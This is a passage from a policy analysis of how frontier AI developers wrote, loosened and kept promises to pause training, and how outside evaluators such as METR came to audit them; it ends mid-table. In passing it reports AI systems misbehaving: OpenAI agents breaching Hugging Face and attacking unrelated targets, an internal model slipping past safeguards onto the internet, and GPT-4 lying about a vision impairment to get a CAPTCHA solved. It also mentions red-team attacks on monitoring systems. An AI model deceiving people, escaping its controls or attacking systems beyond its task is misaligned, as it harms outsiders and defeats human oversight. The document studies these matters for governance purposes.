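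No large developer announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause, and that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, which it later said beat GPT-4 on most tests. Musk, who had signed the letter, announced xAI in July. Meta's Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2 came out that month too, but both were weaker than GPT-4, so the letter's request did not cover them. OpenAI may have complied for a while, but only because the request already fit its schedule.

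Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks the letter was a mistake. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that nobody in 2023 could say what they would do with the extra time. He argued that models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people well, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a reasonable point about research, but a weaker answer to the letter as a whole. The letter also called for time for governments to set up regulators, which did not require better models.

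### Anthropic's condition and its escape clause

Anthropic's first policy came out just as the six months ended, and it replaced the letter's fixed period with a condition. Anthropic would pause training or delay a release whenever it could build stronger models before it could apply the safeguards for the corresponding AI Safety Level. The pause would last until the safeguards were ready.

A company can keep a promise to pause only if it notices the danger in time. Anthropic therefore promised to test its models every three months and to leave a safety margin, so that a model would need about six times as much computing power in training to reach the dangerous level. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that the tests in one area had not been designed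 to establish the sixfold margin. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval between tests to six months. The lapses were small, but inadequate tests could miss the danger that is supposed to trigger a pause.

The promise also had an escape clause, which Anthropic later broadened. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI governance research institute, describes the change. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency that AI could help to stop, such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Under the October 2024 version, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would also press the American government to regulate.

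An ordinary competitor could thus free Anthropic from its promise. Yet Anthropic still presented the policy, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), as a public promise not to train or release a potentially catastrophic model without adequate safeguards. A reader who missed the footnote would have thought the promise much firmer than it was.

### The stopping clauses of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

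OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, bars the company from deploying a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. A model with a "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, and the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The same revision let OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

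This exception is narrower than Anthropic's in one respect, because it applies only if a competitor has released something. OpenAI adopted it six months after Anthropic widened its own exception, and ARC Evals had included an exception for reckless competitors in its original proposal. So the exception spread along with the rule, although OpenAI could easily have thought of it on its own.

Google DeepMind was less definite from the start. In 2024 the company said that if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would pause development or release, or add measures such as more precise tests. In February 2025 it became even less definite and described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Whether it adopted them might depend on whether other developers did.

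Meta's framework of February 2025 has the bluntest wording. Meta would stop development if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario and the company could not reduce the risk. But the word "uniquely" narrows the rule considerably. Meta also promised to protect such a model from theft only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

| Framework | What would stop development | Main exception |
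|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Safeguards for the model's safety level are not ready | An extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | The same | A competitor is at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 and 2025 | A model reaches a warning threshold before safeguards are ready | The company may add tests or other measures instead; some safeguards may depend on competitors |
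| Meta, February 2025 | A model uniquely enables a catastrophe and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Other tools would help an attacker as much |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model reaches the Critical level without adequate safeguards | A competitor has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No general rule | None needed |

By early 2025, then, all four companies had a written stopping rule, and none of the rules was absolute.

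### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic replaced its policy on 24 February 2026. The new text no longer described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called the move away from implied promises to pause its biggest change. Williams and Freund list several others:

- Protecting model weights against thieves working for a state became a recommendation to the industry instead of a future duty of Anthropic's.
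- Anthropic now specifies safeguards only for the next level of capability, where it used to look two levels ahead.
- The old policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.
- Radiological and nuclear weapons disappeared from the list of risks, without an explanation.

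Anthropic relaxed the research threshold when its models were close to crossing it. Two weeks earlier, it had determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the old threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish with confidence. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a positive case that it had reduced the risks of misaligned models to an acceptable level. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised, so it was not simply avoiding the subject.

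Some duties remained unconditional, such as keeping at least the existing ASL-3 protections on models that reach Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Most stronger safeguards now depend on what other companies do. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors did less. It now starts from a lower level and will go higher if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that it strongly believes is more effective, as long as the cost is comparable.

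Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, such as finding more ways around its own safeguards than hundreds of outside bug bounty participants had found. Anthropic grades its progress but calls the goals non-binding. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, it assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it went ahead with them. Anthropic can therefore write in a Risk Report that the industry's risk is unacceptably high and still release the model.

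Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting the policy. Test results had turned out to be ambiguous, so they did not persuade governments or competitors to act when a model came near a threshold. The political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. And one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND, a research organisation, had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have made its undefined higher safety levels easy to meet but thought that would go against the policy's purpose.

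Anthropic's main argument against pausing alone is that if a careful developer stops and the others do not, the careless ones take the lead and the careful one can no longer do safety research on leading models. The argument is sound if Anthropic is more careful than its competitors and its presence at the frontier doesn't speed them up. Critics dispute both claims.

### Whether Anthropic should have kept it

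Karnofsky's defence draws on the experience of developing the ASL-3 protections, which had taken great effort. He also thought sufficient regulation unlikely. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a very costly safeguard or even a pause.

Critics, including the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, thought Anthropic had broken its promise. Many people had believed the promise to pause was binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them. Some had presumably joined the company or defended it in public partly because of that promise. The escape clause helps Anthropic argue that it kept to the letter of its policy, but it weakens the moral defence, because Anthropic knew the promise was conditional and could have said so more often. Abandoning that promise also gives people reason to doubt Anthropic's new ones.

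Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later took a mixed, more favourable view. They reasoned that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that each new model added little risk. Or it could drop the promise openly and explain itself. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

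Williams and Freund still thought something was lost, because a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have pushed governments to act. A report that admits to unacceptable risk while justifying a release will not have the same effect. Anthropic also writes its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, with outside review only in narrow circumstances. They argued that if collective action was the problem, Anthropic ought to lobby harder for regulation and accept more duties, such as minimum staffing for safety work, regardless of what competitors do.

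Anthropic has since answered parts of this. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June Amodei called for mandatory testing. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October, nearly three months early, the company met its goal on finding ways around its safeguards. However, the freedom to pause is not worth much as a commitment, because every company has it.

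### OpenAI's pause and the fear of imitation

Williams and Freund hoped that other companies would copy the Risk Reports and roadmaps, but feared that they would copy only the retreat. OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 does not match what they feared. A swarm of its AI agents had breached Hugging Face and attacked other targets unrelated to their task. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

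OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that for two weeks the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Many other jobs involving Astra had to wait until they met stricter security rules. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

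This is the best evidence that a dominant developer has followed the norm as well as written it down. OpenAI lost time and money by following a rule that began with ARC Evals and Anthropic. But the framework was only part of the cause. OpenAI also cited the Hugging Face incident, and a company whose agents had just attacked outsiders would probably have stopped some work without a framework. The product delay was also short. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, little more than a month after the warning.

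Anthropic did not join in. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the company saw no need to pause. OpenAI went ahead without Anthropic and does not seem to have used its clause on careless competitors.

OpenAI also rewrote its framework, but to broaden it. It said in August that the existing framework was too narrow, and on 18 November it published one covering a model's whole life cycle, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). Google DeepMind's 2026 rules, which let it take competitors' weak safeguards into account, look more like the retreat that Williams and Freund feared. But Google DeepMind had made some safeguards depend on competitors a year before Anthropic did, so on this point Anthropic moved towards Google DeepMind.

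There is no clear case of a competitor copying the roadmap. OpenAI began assessing the risks of internal training and use in the summer of 2026, which resembles part of a Risk Report. Anthropic acknowledged this in a footnote to Amodei's November essay. But California's SB 53 already requires large developers to report regularly on catastrophic risks, and an incident had just occurred inside OpenAI's research systems. Either is a more likely cause than Anthropic's example.

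### The 2026 calls to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Willison counted 1,324 signatures. Fortune (2026) named Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety among the signatories. They signed as individuals and did not ask anyone to use the tools yet. Altman said that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the statement, and he wanted governments to hold the tools and make the decisions, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

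Amodei went further in September, writing that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models. One reason was that AI was now speeding up the research that produces the next AI, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over computers across the whole internet. He proposed that developers give outside evaluators access like an employee's, the only one of his proposals that Anthropic committed itself to. He also proposed that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

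Altman and Musk responded favourably. Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, reports that Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing did not mean stopping. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked why the industry should regulate itself. The leader does have the most to gain from an agreement that preserves the current ranking, which gives competitors a reason to distrust the proposal but doesn't make it wrong.

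On 30 November Anthropic acted alone after all, delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The article also reported that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around safeguards and reached the internet without permission. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work.

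Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly stronger model to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait. This would prevent a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, but it is a small fraction of the time Anthropic thinks others should have to wait.

Hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for evolving limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and for proof of adequate safeguards before each step up. OpenAI suggested measuring the steps by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and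 better models score lower. Perplexity takes little computation to measure, but companies can compare their scores only if they use the same text and count in the same units, and it does not directly measure whether a model can hack or deceive. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, thought that limits that keep evolving amounted to no limits.

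Google and Meta have committed to less. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, broadly agreed with Amodei and Altman on outside testing. Some senior researchers at the two companies signed the July statement. Neither company is known to have announced its own pause or promised to join one.

### Whether a joint promise would hold

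OpenAI and Anthropic have each stopped some training for weeks without waiting for the others, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after its announcement. These pauses show that a growing view reported earlier in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), that no developer could realistically slow down alone, was too strong. But they were short delays by rich companies near the front. No company has yet paused long enough to lose a clear lead, the situation version 3 was written to avoid.

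A long pause depends largely on what a developer would do if it knew its competitor had stopped. Suppose two developers each get the following value from their choices. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Competitor pauses | Competitor continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Continue, if racing ahead is very attractive | 4 | 1 |
| Continue, if racing ahead is frightening | 2 | 1 |

If racing ahead is worth 4, each developer does better by continuing whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a joint promise fails for the same reason as a single one, unless someone punishes cheating. If racing ahead is worth only 2, each developer prefers to pause as long as the other does. A developer that thinks its competitor will pause with probability p expects 3p from pausing and 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, from continuing, so it should pause if p is more than one half. With that much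 trust, a joint norm can succeed without punishment, even though a single company's promise failed.

Anthropic describes itself as being in the trusting kind of game. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, the company expects it would slow or temporarily stop its work if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Any company can easily write this, and it may not be true of one that is behind and sees a pause as its chance to catch up. A pause is also harder to coordinate when more companies must join. If it is worthwhile only when four competitors all join, and each independently keeps its word with probability 0.8, the chance that all four keep it is about 41%. A developer with the values in the table's last row would then continue its work, even though it trusted each competitor fairly well.

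Competitors who agree to pause also risk breaking antitrust law, because they would be jointly holding back a product. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that this risk could deter even beneficial cooperation between developers. About a week after Amodei's September essay, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company of illegally agreeing to slow down and possibly harming paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Public essays that take the same position do not necessarily amount to a legal agreement. But the suit gives company lawyers a good reason to keep any real agreement unwritten, which would make a pause harder to verify.

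Amodei's answer is partly to rely on example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Those companies, he says, then become much more interested in the practice. He adds that this "race to the top" works better for the leading company because it has more influence over the others. If so, the pause was unlikely to spread this way in 2023, when Anthropic was small. Recruitment may also be better at spreading practices that are easy to copy than one that means falling behind competitors.

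Amodei's other answer is legislation. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) reports that he would consider a limit on computing power for AI research but prefers rules that block training or release until the matching safeguards exist, because such rules reward companies for making safer models. A federal centre could decide when a pause was necessary. That would address antitrust concerns and cheating by American companies, but not developers abroad. It would also restore something close to Anthropic's 2023 promise, except that a government would decide when to stop instead of the company.

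## Independent safety audits

A developer that promises to test its models or to stop training usually judges for itself whether it has kept the promise. Researchers and campaigners have long wanted outsiders to check. In December 2026 six large AI companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, although nobody had settled what the auditor would examine.

### From face recognition to GPT-4

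Some early audits of AI products did not need the developer's permission. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran photographs of more than a thousand politicians through face-analysis software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. The programs were almost always right about the sex of lighter-skinned men but wrong about darker-skinned women up to 35% of the time. All three companies released more accurate versions within months. Buolamwini and Deborah Raji later repeated the test and added Amazon, whose software was wrong about 31% of the darker-skinned women. The three companies seem to have improved faster in response to public embarrassment than Amazon did through general technical progress.

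This method works only for products that anyone can use, so it cannot check claims about unreleased models or about how a company makes decisions. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and dozens of colleagues from universities, companies and civil society, argued that published principles were not enough because outsiders could not verify that developers followed them. An independent auditor could check such claims against confidential information and vouch for them without making the information public. Brundage and his colleagues recommended that a task force study how to conduct and pay for audits, but they did not design an auditing system themselves.

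These proposals came partly from inside the industry. Brundage worked at OpenAI at the time, and some of his co-authors worked at Google. He later left OpenAI and in January 2026 launched AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for audits of the leading developers.

ARC Evals, the team that became METR, ran the first well-known outside tests for catastrophic risk in early 2023, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The team connected GPT-4 to a program that let it run commands and plan over many steps, then gave it tasks a model would need to be able to do to copy itself and acquire money. GPT-4 could not do this reliably. In one exercise, it told a freelance worker that it had a vision impairment to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out.

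In its account of the tests, OpenAI said that ARC Evals could not train GPT-4 further to draw out hidden abilities and never had access to the final version, which was better in some relevant ways. The reassuring result therefore applied to a somewhat different model from the one OpenAI released.

In July 2023, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic promised the White House that outside experts would do some of their pre-release testing. So the dominant developers endorsed outside testing long before they endorsed audits.

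### Testing, reviewing and auditing

People often call any outside check an audit, but the checks answer different questions and need different access.

| Check | Question | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | What can the model do, and how does it behave? | The model itself, enough time, and ideally versions without safeguards |
| Reviewing a report | Does the company's evidence support its conclusion? | The unredacted report, the data behind it, and answers from its authors |
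| Auditing conduct | Did the company do what it promised? | Internal records, systems and staff, over a long period, and a standard to measure them against |

Testing a model reveals little about the rest of the company. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay listed in METR's *Updates*, argued that testing before release was not an adequate way to manage risk. Staff may use a powerful model inside the company for months, and an evaluator who arrives a few weeks before launch cannot do anything about that earlier use.

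METR has therefore done more of its work inside the companies. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot study of the danger from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

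These exercises still fall short of auditing conduct the way an accountant audits finances. A financial auditor checks a company's books against accounting standards that the company did not write, and AI has no equivalent. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards for what evaluators inside a company should be able to see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

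### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best public record of what an outsider can learn with a developer's cooperation. They began with a pilot in October 2025, when Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. METR asked for more evidence and got some of it, in writing and in conversation. Both organisations revised their documents as a result.

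The next reviews were more critical. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) replied that the evidence in the report did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It expected Anthropic to correct the public report, and published its original review next to an updated one.

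In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor mattered because Anthropic's threshold for automated research was two years of progress in one. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's report put the central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

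Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough for the gap between 1.97 and 2 to matter. But the public report would have led readers to think that Anthropic was further from its threshold than the company believed, and they could not have discovered this by testing the models alone.

METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models but neither asked for nor received access to those models, according to Brinsa.

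METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. One benchmark index gave 1.9 times, but other reasonable ways of analysing the same index gave 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR's judgement therefore depended heavily on its other evidence, most of which readers cannot see.

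Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. In Brinsa's account, METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

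Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. If the worry is that AI research is moving too fast, publishing methods that speed it up would add to the problem. But those methods are also valuable trade secrets, so outsiders cannot tell whether a given redaction was made for safety or commercial reasons. A second evaluator with access to the same evidence could at least check METR's interpretation of it.

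The terms for evaluators have improved. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's published account. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions of the six METR staff. It can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

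### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected Dario Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. A bank supervisor works for the government and the bank cannot remove them, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR told the press it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

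The financial objections are more mixed. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive. Gyges adds that METR's recent funding included $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation with major donors who have invested in Anthropic, but admits having no proof that Coefficient Giving intended the money for METR.

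METR's published findings count against the harshest version of this criticism, that METR only wants to please Anthropic. In May it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and in November it suggested that Anthropic might have crossed a threshold without saying so. But these findings do not address the criticism about METR's authority, since METR reviewed the August report because Anthropic let it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to request an outside review, but it had not done so for that report when Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discussed the matter.

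Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, call for evaluators who do not depend on developers for access or money. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the plane's certification on the regulator's behalf, and two of the planes later crashed, in 2018 and 2019. They suggest as a model the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents independently of the industry and the aviation regulator and publishes its findings in full.

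Anthropic's other large evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. That would help with the staff shortage, but Accenture also has a business helping clients adopt Claude. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets that standard more easily than Accenture, even with the free tokens it receives.

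Deep access also creates a security risk. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems. It believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Still, every outside organisation that holds a developer's secrets is another place from which they could be stolen.

### The White House accord

Legislators had tried to require audits before the White House took them up. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires safety frameworks but not audits. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models asks signatories to bring in outside evaluators, with some exceptions, but mostly to test models.

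On 29 September 2026 President Trump met the heads of the leading AI developers, and six companies signed a joint commitment: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the developers for policing themselves.

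The companies made four commitments:

- an internal team with enough power to oversee the models and keep them from hacking other systems;
- internal controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- assessment by independent outsiders;
- an independent committee of the board to review the company's progress on its controls.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published deadlines it had agreed with the six companies. Stan (2026) lists the deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

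| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for its technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene the independent board committee that checks compliance |

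It will be easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but much harder to tell whether the auditor has done anything useful, because there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The auditor may also start work a month before the company has any minimum standards to check, and the company will write those standards itself. A firm could meet every deadline by setting a low standard and paying someone to confirm its compliance.

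### What the companies want from an audit

The six signatories do not agree about what audits are for. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the main policy statements of five developers:

- **Anthropic** goes into the most detail on keeping assessors independent, and suggests assigning them to companies at random.
- **OpenAI** wants every state law to require independent audits, along with a public safety framework and incident reports.
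- **Google** favours yearly audits by established audit firms, which would at first check mainly whether a company had followed its own stated process. It also wants procedural protections for the companies under audit.
- **Microsoft**, in a document from 2023, connects outside testing to a government licence.
- **Meta** does not mention external audits at all.

Random assignment of auditors matters more than it may seem. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested it on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the experiment, some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid these auditors, and inspectors sometimes rechecked their readings. The assigned auditors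 reported far more honestly, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, and pollution is easier to measure than AI risk. But the results are a good reason to worry about the White House deadline, which requires only that each company hire an auditor.

Google's approach has a different weakness, because companies write their own thresholds. Checking whether a company followed its own process is feasible, and an accounting firm could probably do it without knowing much about AI. But Barkett and colleagues warn that an organisation can complete every safety procedure and still drift towards disaster.

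A standards body could supply criteria that no single company controls. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to create one without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. Google publicly proposed an industry-funded body under government supervision, so the plan omits the supervision that would have reassured outsiders most. Common standards from three competitors would still be better than six companies each writing their own. But the standards would suit the three leaders best, and smaller developers would have reason to complain if customers or governments began to require them.

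### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

Companies signed two more declarations that autumn. One was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) names ten companies that signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as the much smaller Cohere, Hugging Face, Mistral and Synthesia. France and five other countries also signed, but Google, Meta and the American government did not.

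The Dumfries House Principles followed in early December. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that holds conferences on relations with the United States, drafted them after King Charles invited AI companies and others to a meeting in Scotland. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the signatories.

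| Text | Who convened or drafted it | Duties that an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | The US administration | Hiring an auditor, forming a safety team and adopting internal standards, all by fixed dates |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | The French president | Having a shutdown mechanism and submitting to outside testing |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | The Ditchley Foundation | Hardly any; models should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and under human control |

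In principle, an outsider could check the Paris promises by asking a company to demonstrate its shutdown mechanism or name its testers. But the signatories agreed on no common limits for risk, so a tester would have nothing to compare the results with. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration was too weak. The ten Dumfries principles, which a non-profit drafted, are vaguer still. They also cover the environment, fairness and human dignity, and two auditors could easily disagree about whether a model is honest by design. They are thus the least useful text to an auditor, although their breadth probably made them easier to sign.

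### How much the advocates and the government contributed

Outside advocates supplied the idea of an audit and most of the practical experience. METR had been testing models for more than three years before the accord. Anthropic was its closest partner, and Amodei committed the company to embedded evaluators earlier in September, before the White House meeting. In its October announcement, Anthropic attributed METR's access to both Amodei's commitment and the accord. The advocates also influenced other dominant developers before any recent pressure from Washington, since Google, Meta and OpenAI joined METR's pilot in February. METR also lists Amazon as a partner in such pilots.

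Those companies had agreed to give one evaluator access for particular projects but had not promised to continue, and advocates had spent six years asking for a more permanent arrangement. All six companies then promised one on the same day at the White House. Meta is the clearest case of government influence, because it signed a promise of outside audits even though such audits do not appear in its main policy statement. The administration also set the common deadlines.

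The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did much to bring the government and the companies together. Duball describes a flood of such incidents and developers' calls to slow down as part of the background to the accord. OpenAI also faced a class action over the break-in, and a company that expects to be in court has a selfish reason to want an outsider to certify its safety. The threat of a federal law was probably a weaker motive, since Trump opposed one and Congress could not agree.

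The government adopted little of what the advocates proposed. Brundage and his colleagues wanted checks that would let outsiders verify a developer's claims, and METR's terms at least make it possible to learn that evidence is missing. The published deadlines include no right for auditors to see records, speak to staff or publish their findings. The auditor deadline requires the least of Anthropic, which already had METR, Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio as evaluators when the White House announced it. It requires more of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, and their choice of auditors will be the first real evidence of whether they wanted independent audits or only wanted to promise them.

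## The theories tested against the cases

Dominant developers have endorsed or adopted some version of each of the eight rules. For each rule, the table gives the highest level reached by a dominant developer other than the originator. Times are counted from the originator's first statement of the rule, or from the originator's founding if it never gave a date for the rule.

| Rule | Originator and its size then | Highest level reached | Time taken | Strongest pressure at adoption | Cost to the adopter |
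|---|---|---|---|---|---|
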